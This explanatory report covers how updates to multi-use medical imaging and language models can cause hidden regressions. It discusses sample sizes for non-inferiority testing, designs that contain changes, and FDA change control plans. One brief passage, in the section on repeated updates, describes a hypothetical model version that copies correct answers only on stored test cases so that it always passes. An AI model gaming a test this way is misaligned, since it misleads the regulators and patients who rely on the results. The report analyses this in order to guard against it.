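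If developers could predict which correct answers an update will make wrong, they could send those cases to a person or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (August 2026) tested whether such predictions are possible in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using five updates within families of open language models and a sixth to a much stronger model. Across the first five, 2.6% to 55.2% of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the update and the test.

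When Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 3, 277 answers on a test of 3,000 multiple-choice questions went from right to wrong. That is 9.2% of all questions but 29.1% of the 951 that Llama 3 had answered correctly. Some of those 951 answers were probably lucky guesses, which a new version would easily get wrong.

Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs, including the new version's confidence in its answer and how much the two versions' probabilities differed. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while differences in probability helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No sign was best for every task or every update, and combining them rarely helped.

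On the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 among answers known to have been correct before the update, but only 0.59 to 0.63 across all questions. The lower range is more realistic because a hospital wouldn't know at the time of use whether the old version's answer was right.

Sheng and Lu also sent the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version in three of the update and test combinations. This repaired up to 40% of the negative flips, but overall accuracy clearly improved in only one combination, by 1.8 points, because the old version also brought back errors that the new one had corrected. They chose the warning signs used to identify these questions after seeing the results, so the method might do worse in a real deployment.

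None of the tests used medical questions or images, and the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Checking for several of the warning signs also requires access to a model's internal calculations, so a manufacturer whose supplier provides only the model's answers could not use them. Nor could it send a case back to the old version if the supplier had withdrawn it.

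## How much testing would show that an update harmed no group?

Testing can show that any loss from an update is smaller than a limit set in advance, called the non-inferiority margin, but it can't show that the update did no harm. For one condition in one patient group, showing this can take about 100 confirmed cases if developers run the old and new versions on the same patients. Covering every condition in every group takes far more cases than most test sets contain, and each way of reducing that number can hide a loss.

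Testing a model with many uses requires a table of results rather than a single score. Each row is a task, such as detecting pneumonia on a chest X-ray, and each column is a patient group, such as women over 80 or patients at one hospital. Each cell needs its own margin, because a 5-point fall in sensitivity matters more for a collapsed lung than for a harmless cyst. Specificity needs a margin too, because an update could maintain its sensitivity by raising more false alarms. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* describes ways to test both on the same patients.

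### One cell of the table

Suppose an update lowers sensitivity in one cell from 90% to 80%. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting the fall (the test's power), using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If they test each version on different patients, they need about 199 cases for each version, or 398 in total.

They need fewer if they run both versions on the same cases. Let b be the share of cases that flip from right to wrong (negative flips) and c the share that flip from wrong to right. Then

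cases needed ≈ (1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²))² ÷ (b − c)²

If 12% of cases flip from right to wrong and 2% flip from wrong to right, the developers need about 108 cases. A slightly different formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives about 96. The number rises quickly if more cases flip in both directions, even if sensitivity still falls by 10 points.

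| Flip to wrong | Flip to right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 77 |
| 12% | 2% | 108 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 18% | 8% | 202 |

The last row applies if the two versions' errors are unrelated. The 2% in the second row may be too low, because Yan and colleagues found about 5% of cases flipping each way between two copies of one model. Developers rarely know these rates in advance, but they can count the flips partway through a study and recalculate the sample size it needs, as *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* proposes.

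A test that detects no fall does not show that there was none. With 20 cases instead of 108, the same test would miss the 10-point fall about four times in five. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the update passes only if the data rule this out, as Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) explain in *Beyond Point Estimates*. If the sample is too small, this test blocks a harmless update instead of letting a harmful one through.

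Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of the breast screening product Transpara. Among 200 interval cancers, the new version missed 24 that the old one had flagged and flagged 23 that the old one had missed. The share of cancers flagged fell by 0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 6 points to a loss of about 7. The update would pass with a margin of 10 points but not with one of 5.

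The table gives rough sample sizes for an update that truly changes nothing on average, if 5% of cases flip each way.

| Margin | Cases for an 80% chance of passing | Cases for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 79 | 106 |
| 5 points | 314 | 421 |
| 2 points | 1,963 | 2,627 |

These figures are for independent cases. A model's predictions for several images of one patient tend to be right or wrong together, and Hong and colleagues show that ignoring this makes confidence intervals too narrow. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, 108 images provide about as much information as 43 independent ones.

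### From cases to patients

If a condition affects 1 in 1,000 patients, finding 108 cases means testing about 108,000 unselected patients. Even measuring one version's sensitivity takes many patients. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* reports that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 points takes 692 patients when 20% have the condition. When 1 in 1,000 have it, the same calculation gives about 138,000 patients.

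The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to breast screening with or without AI support, so it had separate samples. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first analysis covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Even that difference, a fifth more cancers, narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052).

Developers can run the old and new versions on the same patients without affecting care. *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) describes such "shadow execution" for eight users of an insulin-dosing system. Both algorithms received identical live inputs, and the researchers recorded when their outputs differed by more than a set amount. The experimental code did not influence doses.

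For a diagnostic model, this could also save doctors' time. Only patients on whom the two versions disagree affect the difference in sensitivity, so doctors could establish the true diagnosis for those patients alone. If the versions disagreed on 2% of 108,000 patients, doctors would review about 2,160. The reviews would show how many cases the update newly caught and how many it newly missed, but calculating the loss as a share of all cases would still require an estimate of how many patients had the condition. The method also requires keeping the old version available.

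### Two hundred cells at once

A model with 20 tasks and 10 patient groups has 200 task-group cells. If developers test each cell for a change at the 5% level, they can expect about 10 false alarms from an update that changed nothing. With two-sided tests, about half of these would look like losses and half like gains.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. This limits the chance of one or more false alarms to 5%, but it also makes real losses harder to detect. With 108 cases in the cell, the chance of detecting the fall from 90% to 80% drops from 80% to about 18%. Restoring that chance to 80% would take about 281 cases.

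Requiring every cell to pass a non-inferiority test avoids this problem, because an update that exceeds the margin in any cell must still pass that cell's test. But harmless updates then almost never pass. If a harmless update has a 90% chance of passing each cell's test and the results are independent, its chance of passing all 200 is 0.9²⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion. Real cells overlap, since a woman over 80 at one hospital belongs to several groups. The true chance would therefore be higher, but at most 90%.

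A harmless update would need a 99.95% chance of passing in each cell to have a 90% chance of passing all 200 independent tests. If the margin is 10 points and the update changes 5% of cases from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, each cell needs about 275 cases, or 55,000 in all if each case counts in only one cell. Finding 275 cases of a condition with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 would take about 275,000 patients in each group.

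Existing datasets fall far short of this. In RadImageNet, the collection that Kaiser and colleagues used, some MRI classes have only four to eight test images. Divided among 10 groups, that is an average of less than one image per group. Even without dividing them, a model that gets all four images of a class right could still have a true sensitivity below 50% for that class.

Larger datasets have the same problem when the groups are specific. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two types of model for predicting death in hospital, using 50,650 intensive-care admissions and 158 patient groups. Of the groups for which a required sample size could be calculated, 36.5% had enough data. The figure was 75% for groups defined by one characteristic, 31% for two and zero for three. The group of patients under 40 with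 no other recorded illnesses had too little data even with 4,106 admissions, presumably because few of them died. The study covered a single task with a fairly common outcome.

No group met the study's full criteria for high priority, with or without a correction for multiple tests. Adu Bonsu warns that this doesn't rule out meaningful differences. When groups are small, the method can also report differences that don't exist. In simulated groups of 25 patients with no true difference between the models, it did so 60.6% of the time.

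### Ways to need fewer cases

Hospitals can collect known cases of a rare condition, so developers need 108 cases rather than 108,000 patients. This assumes that the collected cases resemble the cases the model will be used on. Archives mostly contain diagnosed cases, so they underrepresent the ones doctors miss. The Transpara update clearly improved detection of cancers radiologists had found at screening, but not of interval cancers. A test set drawn only from cancers found at screening would not have shown this difference.

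Developers can also rank cells by how much harm a loss would do and test the most serious first. In a method called gatekeeping, they fix this order in advance and stop at the first failure, so each test can use the full 5% error rate. But an update may cause losses in cells far down the list, because hidden coupling can affect uses that nobody connected with the update.

Ranking groups from data is no more dependable. Adu Bonsu built an index that combines the disagreement between two models with each group's death rate. In a simulation with one planted failure, the index ranked the right group first in 74.6% of runs, while disagreement alone did so in 11.4%. On real patients, however, the index's ranking in one part of the data had almost no correlation (0.032) with a ranking by disagreement in another part.

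Hierarchical models estimate all the cells together and pull each cell's result towards the average, most strongly where cases are few:

adjusted loss = w × (loss in the cell) + (1 − w) × (average loss), where w = τ² ÷ (τ² + s²)

Here τ is the typical spread of true losses between cells, and s is the standard error of the cell's own result. Suppose that 7 of 20 cases of a rare disease flip to wrong and 1 flips to right. The measured loss is 30 points and s is about 12. If the average loss is zero and τ is 5 points, the adjusted loss is only about 4 points, and its 95% interval has an upper limit of about 13. This correction is sensible if the true losses follow a bell curve, but it removes most of a real loss if the update has ruined detection of one disease and left the rest alone.

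Sequential testing needs fewer cases because developers can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary test, checking after every case would eventually produce a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that avoids this. The tester starts with a score of 1. If the target accuracy is 90% and the tester suspects that it is really 70%, each wrong answer multiplies the score by 3 (30% ÷ 10%) and each right answer multiplies it by about 0.78 (70% ÷ 90%). If the model meets its target in every group tested, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The score takes about 20 cases on average to reach 20 if accuracy is 70%, and about 160 if accuracy is 80%.

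The tester can choose each new case based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system's answers agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% depending on the category. Their automated tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given each case's category.

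A less skilful tester may miss the failing group. In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, tests that sampled evenly across known groups often passed models that had a failing group. They also looked only for failing groups that made up at least 5% of cases, which excludes a condition with a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 unless the test is limited to patients who have it. Their method compares the new version with a fixed target rather than with the old version, so a group whose performance fell from 98% to 91% would still meet a target of 90%.

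Synthetic cases could fill the empty cells if they include whatever makes the model fail. A generator trained on RadImageNet's 37 images of one midfoot injury could produce thousands more, but these might be only slight variations on the originals. If the generator and the diagnostic model learned from the same data, they may have the same gaps, and the model would then do well on the synthetic cases but badly on real patients.

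In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) tested successive versions of AI systems that analyse drug studies and product experiments. The tests used newly simulated data in which the correct conclusion was "no effect" or "not equivalent". Without these tests, the rate of wrong positive conclusions reached 9.8% in one example and 18.3% in the other, against a target of 5%. With them, it stayed at or below 4.5%. The method's guarantee covers only the types of data the researchers simulated, and it is much harder to specify every way a rare tumour can look on a scan.

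### When updates keep coming

A test set becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose between versions. They learn something about its cases even from a plain "approved" or "rejected", and later versions may fit those cases rather than patients in general. In an extreme example from Sun and colleagues, a version copies a sound method's answers on every stored test case and is wrong on everything else, so it would always pass.

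Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tries to exploit this feedback. The developer submitted 50 updates, all worse than the original model, and tested each on the same 100 cases without correcting for reuse. At least one update was approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the test results indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

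Corrections for reuse kept the chance of approving any inferior update to 10%, but some also blocked good ones. In a second simulation of up to 15 updates, most of them improvements, a standard Bonferroni correction approved two on average, while the best method approved 5.5. When an update passed, this method moved that test's share of the permitted error to later tests. The developer also had to specify in advance a procedure for producing updates, and the method could approve good updates more easily if they performed much like those the procedure would have produced.

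Collecting a new test set for each update avoids the problem but makes results harder to compare. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), by Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at FDA, gives the example of a model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 when both the model and the test set change. If the old version also scores 0.8 on the new test set, the update did not cause the rise. The paper proposes measuring both versions on the new data ("learning") and the new version on earlier test sets ("retention"). Measuring retention could reveal forgetting, but it requires reusing old test sets. The paper's case studies involved a single task, with 300 test patients at each step. A model with many uses would need a separate measurement for each cell.

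Small losses can also add up even if every test is accurate. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and updates take turns lowering sensitivity and specificity by 2.5 points, each time raising the other measure by 1.25. Each update is within the margin of the version before it, but after 20 updates both measures are 12.5 points lower.

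In the simulations, comparing each update only with the latest version regularly allowed this decline. Comparing it only with the original version prevented a long decline but allowed later improvements to be lost. Requiring each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version controlled the decline, but slowed approval when updates brought large improvements.

A long series of updates also needs a limit on its total risk of error. Sun and colleagues divide a fixed total risk among an unlimited number of updates, giving about 61% of it to the first and 0.6% to the tenth. Later updates therefore need stronger evidence, and so more test cases. Sun and colleagues can simulate as many cases as they need, but a hospital has to wait for patients.

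Changes in the patient population can invalidate these limits. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. In the 2019 simulations by Feng and colleagues, error control failed when the better of two versions kept changing. They suggest that experts review the system comprehensively every couple of years, with automatic tests for the updates in between.

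## Can a model be built so that changes stay contained?

Developers can fully contain a change if the update doesn't alter anything that computes the model's answers in other uses, because those answers then stay the same for every patient. If an update retrains shared weights, developers can only make harm in other uses less likely and then measure what remains. No design prevents an update from harming patient groups within the use it changes.

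### A frozen backbone with separate adapters

In the strictest design, developers freeze one numbered version of the backbone and stop training it. Each use gets its own output head and its own adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts the backbone's features. A router sends each image to the right adapter. For a chest X-ray, the model computes

answer = X-ray head(backbone(preprocessed image, X-ray adapter))

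Suppose developers retrain the dermatology adapter and head, which the model doesn't use for X-rays. If the router still sends X-rays to the X-ray adapter, and the preprocessing, backbone and X-ray parts are unchanged, the model performs the same calculation on a given X-ray as before and gets the same answer.

This short proof does what testing could not, because it covers every task and patient group outside dermatology with a margin of zero.

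In practice, the uses may share more than developers realise:

- Many networks rescale features with running averages of their training data. These averages aren't weights, so training can change them even when the weights are frozen.
- A retrained router may send some X-rays to a different adapter. A fixed router can do the same if a scanner starts to label its files differently.
- New resizing or contrast settings for skin images also affect X-rays if both go through the same code.
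- Two uses may share an adapter, as in Nejati Manzari and colleagues' model, which forgot its first specialty.
- One head may feed another, as in the driving model SceneMiner.
- A shared list of possible answers can change a result even if the features stay the same, because a newly added disease may outscore the old answer.
- The supplier of a third-party foundation model may replace the backbone.

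### Experts for each modality

*Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* tests a version of this design on medical images. The model turns images and texts into lists of numbers and learns to give an image and its matching text similar lists. It can then find the report that belongs to a scan, or classify a scan by comparing it with a description of each disease.

The researchers first trained a core model on seven modalities: X-ray, CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, dermatology and endoscopy. In every fourth layer of this 24-layer model, an image passes through a shared part and an expert for its modality, and the layer adds the two outputs. The image's modality label alone determines the expert.

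The researchers then added fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye, and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. Each got a new expert spanning all 24 layers, trained on 88,143 image–text pairs for fundus and 19,396 for OCT. The researchers froze the shared parts, the old experts and the text encoder. They also converted the layers that had no experts, without changing the calculation for the old modalities.

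The core model's scores did not change on any of seven retrieval tests, one for each original modality. Each score averages how often the correct match ranks in the top 1, top 10 and top 50. The saved features were also byte-for-byte identical.

For comparison, the researchers adapted four other medical models to the eye images with LoRA matrices shared by all modalities. Scores fell in 27 of 28 combinations of model and test. CT scores fell most, by 11 to 33 percentage points. The only gain was 0.57 points, for one model on MRI. The new training included no old data, which made such losses more likely.

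In a separate experiment, all five models received the same 20,000 fundus pairs, then the same 16,000 OCT pairs. The table shows the changes in retrieval scores, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Fundus gain | OCT gain | Fundus loss after OCT training | Pathology loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New experts, old parts frozen | 14.95 | 9.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BiomedCLIP with LoRA | 13.95 | 11.58 | 9.85 | 6.11 |
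| BIOMEDICA with LoRA | 15.47 | 10.53 | 7.59 | 3.22 |
| ConceptCLIP with LoRA | 13.78 | 9.01 | 5.33 | 5.39 |
| UniMed-CLIP with LoRA | 11.69 | 10.50 | 15.29 | 2.97 |

The model with experts showed no forgetting, but its final OCT score was the lowest of the five, at 13.6%, while the other four scored between 15.5% and 15.9%. Those four may have seen eye images in their original training, so freezing may not fully explain the gap.

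Scores did fall on two benchmarks in another comparison, between smaller models trained with and without experts. Balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes) fell from 0.535 to 0.511 for pneumonia on X-rays and from 0.433 to 0.429 for skin lesions. Both drops are small, and the pneumonia scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The researchers trained each version only once.

Adding the fundus expert also affected the full model's probabilities for other inputs, because it changed a learned number that the model multiplies all similarities by before converting them into probabilities. The order of the answers stays the same, so the retrieval tests could not detect the change. But suppose an X-ray's similarity to "pneumonia" exceeds its similarity to "normal" by 0.02. The probability of pneumonia is 73% with a multiplier of 50 and 88% with a multiplier of 100. A product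 that raises an alert at 80% would do so only in the second case, even though the X-ray's features are identical in both.

Experts also separate uses less finely than individual adapters do. The same expert handles pneumonia and rib fractures on X-rays, so retraining it for one can change results for the other. Retraining the shared parts can change results for every modality. The researchers point out that the guarantee that changes stay contained comes from leaving the old calculations unchanged, and routing alone doesn't provide it.

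### Adding tasks to a chest CT model

In *MAFM^3*, Qazi, Nwadike and colleagues (2025) added new tasks as well as a new modality. They used data from 488 patients to adapt CT-CLIP, a model trained to classify chest CT scans, to head and neck cancer. They froze its original weights and added LoRA matrices inside the backbone, small layers after it, and a decoder for outlining tumours.

One new task was to predict which patients would relapse sooner. Performance was scored with the C-index, the chance of ranking two patients correctly, where 0.5 is guessing. The adapted model reached 0.721 with scans and patient records, against 0.661 for an existing model. It reached only 0.626 with scans alone, and only 0.566 without the LoRA matrices. The frozen chest features evidently held little of what this task needed, although the dataset was also small.

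The adapted model scored higher than a specialist model at outlining tumours, with a Dice score of 0.628 compared with 0.609. The Dice score measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The adapted model's score rose to 0.657 when it also received PET scans, which show metabolic activity. The specialist model had only CT, so this last gain may come from the extra scan.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its old skills as it gains new ones, but they report results only for the new tasks and leave tests of forgetting over longer sequences of tasks to future work. The design should preserve chest CT classification if chest scans bypass all the new modules, including the retrained position codes, which encode where each part of a scan lies. Each task therefore needs its own copy of those codes. A person currently selects the modules, and an automatic router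 would add another part through which new tasks could affect old ones.

### Gradient projection

Other methods let an update change shared weights but discourage it from harming other uses. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a method called PCGrad, which computes a separate gradient for each task. If two gradients point against each other, it removes the opposing part of each before adding them:

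corrected gA = gA − (gA·gB ÷ |gB|²) gB

and likewise for gB. In the earlier example of conflicting gradients, gA was (1, 0) and gB was (−3, 1), and an ordinary step raised loss A by 2η. PCGrad changes the gradients to (0.1, 0.3) and (0, 1). Loss A now falls by 0.1η, but loss B falls by only η instead of 7η. Protecting A costs B most of its progress.

With two tasks, a small enough PCGrad step raises neither loss on the data used to compute the gradients. With three or more, removing one conflict can create another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad's convergence proof covers only two tasks. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) shows that training can also stall, because two gradients that point in exactly opposite directions are both corrected to zero. Yu and colleagues consider exact opposition unlikely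 in practice, since gradients computed from small batches of data are noisy.

In their 2020 experiments, a network trained with PCGrad on 20 groups of everyday images was 71% accurate, compared with 67.7% for separate networks. Adding PCGrad to a network with learned routing raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The 2022 studies mentioned earlier found no consistent advantage over plain joint training. Most methods of this kind also need extra computation, according to *CRLoMTL* (2026), which reviews PCGrad's successors.

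*The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found modest effects in models that write chest X-ray reports while also learning supporting tasks such as disease classification. The gradients for report writing and the supporting tasks conflicted 53.8% of the time. The table shows how well one model's reports identified 14 types of finding under different training methods.

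| Training method | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum of losses | 0.615 | 0.617 | 0.589 |
| CAGrad (favours the task that improves least) | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.596 |
| MMPareto | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.073 |
| CAME-Grad (their own method) | 0.633 | 0.637 | 0.607 |

CAGrad made the reports more precise but slightly less sensitive, and MMPareto made them much worse. Zhang and colleagues tuned their own method for each model but ran the others with default settings, which favours theirs. Their method also lengthens the gradient after correcting its direction. On a second model, the full method raised F1 from 0.418 to 0.438, but it still reached 0.436 without the direction correction, so removing conflict contributed almost nothing there. It mattered more on a third model. They give no results for individual findings, so the averages could hide a loss on a rare one.

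### Staying close to the old version

Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2020, targets negative flips directly. Their version, focal distillation, penalises the new model for giving different outputs from the old one, with six times as much weight on training examples that the old model got right. Raising this weight from 6 to 21 removed the benefit. MUSCLE later applied a similar idea to language models.

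Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, mixed the two versions after training. They continued training the old model on old and new data together, then averaged the weights:

final weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

A larger α gives fewer negative flips but loses more of the improvement. Developers can adjust α without retraining. The table compares both methods with ordinary retraining, counting negative flips as a share of all test cases.

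| Method and update | Flips, ordinary retraining | Flips, with method | Accuracy, ordinary retraining | Accuracy, with method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation, same images and network | 6.4% | 2.4% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Focal distillation, larger network | 4.9% | 2.9% | 74.2% | 73.5% |
| Focal distillation, 500 new image classes | 8.1% | 7.4% | 76.4% | 74.9% |
| Interpolation, more voice-assistant requests | 3.3% | 1.4% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
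| Interpolation, 13 new types of request | 3.2% | 1.4% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Interpolation, one new news topic | 3.5% | 3.6% | 87.9% | 87.6% |

Both methods worked well when the possible answers stayed the same. Results were mixed when the update added classes, the case closest to adding a disease. None of these experiments used medical data or showed which classes the remaining flips affected.

Interpolation also requires the two versions to have similar weights. When Schumann and colleagues interpolated between the old model and one trained separately, the accuracy of the intermediate models collapsed. A manufacturer therefore couldn't use this method to make a supplier's switch to an unrelated model less disruptive.

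### What isolation costs

Isolation keeps uses of a model from helping each other as well as from harming each other. If developers freeze the backbone, new CT data cannot improve features that the MRI expert uses. This may matter most for rare conditions, where Kaiser and colleagues' experts did better alongside a generalist.

A frozen backbone also keeps its faults. If it relies on a spurious correlation, every adapter receives features with that flaw. An adapter may learn to compensate, but it can't restore information that the backbone has discarded. Replacing the backbone changes every use, so the manufacturer has to test all of them again.

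The manufacturer could instead keep the old backbone for X-rays and use a new one for dermatology. That preserves the guarantee, but each further split brings the product closer to a set of separate specialist models. Experts already take up a lot of space. The model with nine modalities stores 1.28 billion parameters but uses about 355 million to process an image.

### What a regulator could check

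A regulator could confirm some of these guarantees by comparing the old and new versions' files, but would need test results for the rest.

| Design | What inspection can establish | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone with separate adapters and heads | Answers in the other uses are unchanged | The changed use, in every patient group |
| Modality experts, with shared parts frozen | Answers in the other modalities are unchanged | Every task in the changed modality |
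| Modality experts, with shared parts retrained | Which parts changed | Every use |
| Gradient projection, positive-congruent training or interpolation | Which method the developers used | Every use |

For the first two designs, the inspection must cover everything on the path from image to answer, including stored averages, routing rules, preprocessing code, score multipliers, lists of possible answers and alert thresholds. The regulator could then ask the manufacturer to run both versions on the same stored images under the same conditions. Any difference in the final output would disprove the claim of isolation. Matching outputs would support the inspection's findings but not prove isolation, since a fault might affect only images outside the sample. This check doesn't need confirmed diagnoses because it compares the versions with each other.

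The check should compare final probabilities and alerts as well as features, or it could miss a change like the one in the multiplier. The check also depends on access to the model. If a supplier runs the backbone on its own servers and provides only outputs, the manufacturer can't compare the weights and has to rely on testing or the supplier's assurances.

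## What does FDA change control require for effects outside the planned change?

FDA recommends that a manufacturer updating one function of an AI device also check that the other functions haven't become worse. But the manufacturer proposes which functions to check, how large a loss to accept and how many patients to test. These recommendations are part of FDA's advice on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), which FDA authorises together with a device and which list future changes the manufacturer may make without a new application. Most makers of AI devices don't use a PCCP, so they first judge for themselves whether an update could affect safety enough to need FDA review.

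### When a changed device needs a new submission

Devices that need FDA authorisation get it in one of three main ways. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the manufacturer must provide its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

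FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the rules for later changes also differ. A 510(k) device needs a new submission for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in its intended use. The threshold is lower for a PMA device, which needs a supplement for any change affecting safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. The manufacturer records smaller changes in its quality system, the procedures it must follow for design, testing and production.

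The manufacturer makes the first assessment of whether a change crosses the threshold, which is hard if the change has unexpected effects. In the earlier example of a shared imaging model, retraining the backbone on skin images pushed a pneumonia patient's X-ray score below the level that triggers an alert. A manufacturer that reran its X-ray tests would recognise a significant change, but one that tested only skin images might send FDA a submission about dermatology alone, or none at all.

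The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that new submissions can delay improvements. FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2019 to reduce these delays, and Congress authorised them in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A PCCP covers only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. FDA officials called the PCCP "a fully optional mechanism" in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers.

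FDA published its guidance on PCCPs for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same title and three-part plan. The requirements on side effects also seem to be the same. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise the new version as calling for "verification that non-targeted specs do not degrade" and for assessing the changes both individually and together. The page numbers they give for the flowchart and examples match the 2024 text, so any revisions were probably small.

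The guidance isn't binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation, but an authorised plan is binding. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device would generally count as adulterated and misbranded under US law, and FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. A promise to retest the other functions is therefore enforceable in this way only if it is in the plan.

FDA can push for such a promise during its review. Before authorising a plan, it must find that the device meets the legal standard with each planned change, and it has legal authority to set performance requirements for those changes. If FDA can't resolve a problem with the plan, it may authorise the device after the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

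### Describing the planned changes

The first part of a PCCP is the description of modifications. FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to test. Suitable changes include better accuracy after retraining on new data, compatibility with more scanners, and better performance in a particular group of patients. All changes must stay within the device's intended use and should generally stay within its indications, the conditions and patients it is for.

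FDA illustrates the limits with six hypothetical products. The table covers five of them.

| Product | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients | Fewer false alarms, with little or no loss of sensitivity | Predicting instability before it starts |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with suitable cameras | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or directly by patients |
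| Ventilator advice | Better settings for patients with one condition | The same change, tested against a different reference standard |
| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | Higher sensitivity and specificity | A claim of better performance in some children |
| Feeding tube checker for chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting a collapsed lung |

FDA reads a plan strictly, as the ventilator example shows. The manufacturer made the change described in the plan but had to use a different method to establish the correct answer, so the authorisation no longer covered the change.

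FDA's preference for a few narrow changes limits what a manufacturer sets out to change, but not how far the effects spread inside the model. For example, "Retrain the model to detect more rib fractures" describes one change with a measurable goal. Retraining only the rib-fracture output head leaves the model's other functions unchanged, but retraining a shared backbone also changes the features those functions use.

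The description must also state whether all customers will receive the same update. FDA will consider plans that adapt a device to a particular hospital or to individual patients. If the device's functions share a backbone, adapting one function to a hospital could change all the others at that hospital, and test results from the standard version would then no longer apply to them.

### The protocol for testing a change

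The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The manufacturer must link each planned change to specific methods for all four steps. FDA also wants the manufacturer to set the limits for passing, called acceptance criteria, in advance.

Under the most important clause on side effects, the manufacturer's testing should show that the updated device meets its new targets and still meets any specification outside the planned change that "may be impacted by the modification". Where applicable, the manufacturer should test the entire device after each change and after the planned changes are made together.

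FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This helps prevent bio-creep, the gradual decline in performance that can occur when each update only has to stay close to the version before it. In the earlier example with a 5-point margin, the seventh update would fail the comparison with the original because its sensitivity would be 6.25 points lower.

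The two baselines don't fully protect improvements, though. Suppose the first update raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, and the next three lower it to 86%, 82% and 78%. With a 5-point margin, all would pass, because each drop is only 4 points and the last version is only 2 points below the original. But the device would now miss 12 more of every 100 patients with the condition than its best version did. Comparing each update with every approved version would prevent this, but Feng and colleagues found that this rule could slow good updates.

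The manufacturer proposes the non-inferiority margin; FDA doesn't set one. In FDA's patient-alarm example, sensitivity must stay within "a pre-specified non-inferiority margin of z%" of the original device's. FDA also asks how the manufacturer will choose its sample size but gives no minimum.

An appendix contains further questions for manufacturers to consider, several of which bear directly on hidden coupling:

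- If the manufacturer retrains only part of the software, how will it make sure that other functions and components stay the same?
- How will it measure the effect of the change on the device's other functions?
- Which high-risk patient groups and scanning methods need separate tests?
- How will it check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity?
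- If it plans to reuse test data, how will it keep developers from learning too much about them?

These questions would prompt a careful manufacturer to look for effects outside the planned change. But FDA presents them as examples, says not all of them apply to every device, and doesn't state what a sufficient answer would be.

The guidance also covers results for earlier patients. If the manufacturer can rerun their data through the updated model, FDA asks whether it will do so and whether it will tell people when a result changes in a clinically meaningful way. This is close to asking about negative flips, but FDA doesn't ask for a count of the cases that only the old version got right. An update could therefore meet every criterion for average performance while changing many individual answers, as the Transpara update did for interval cancers.

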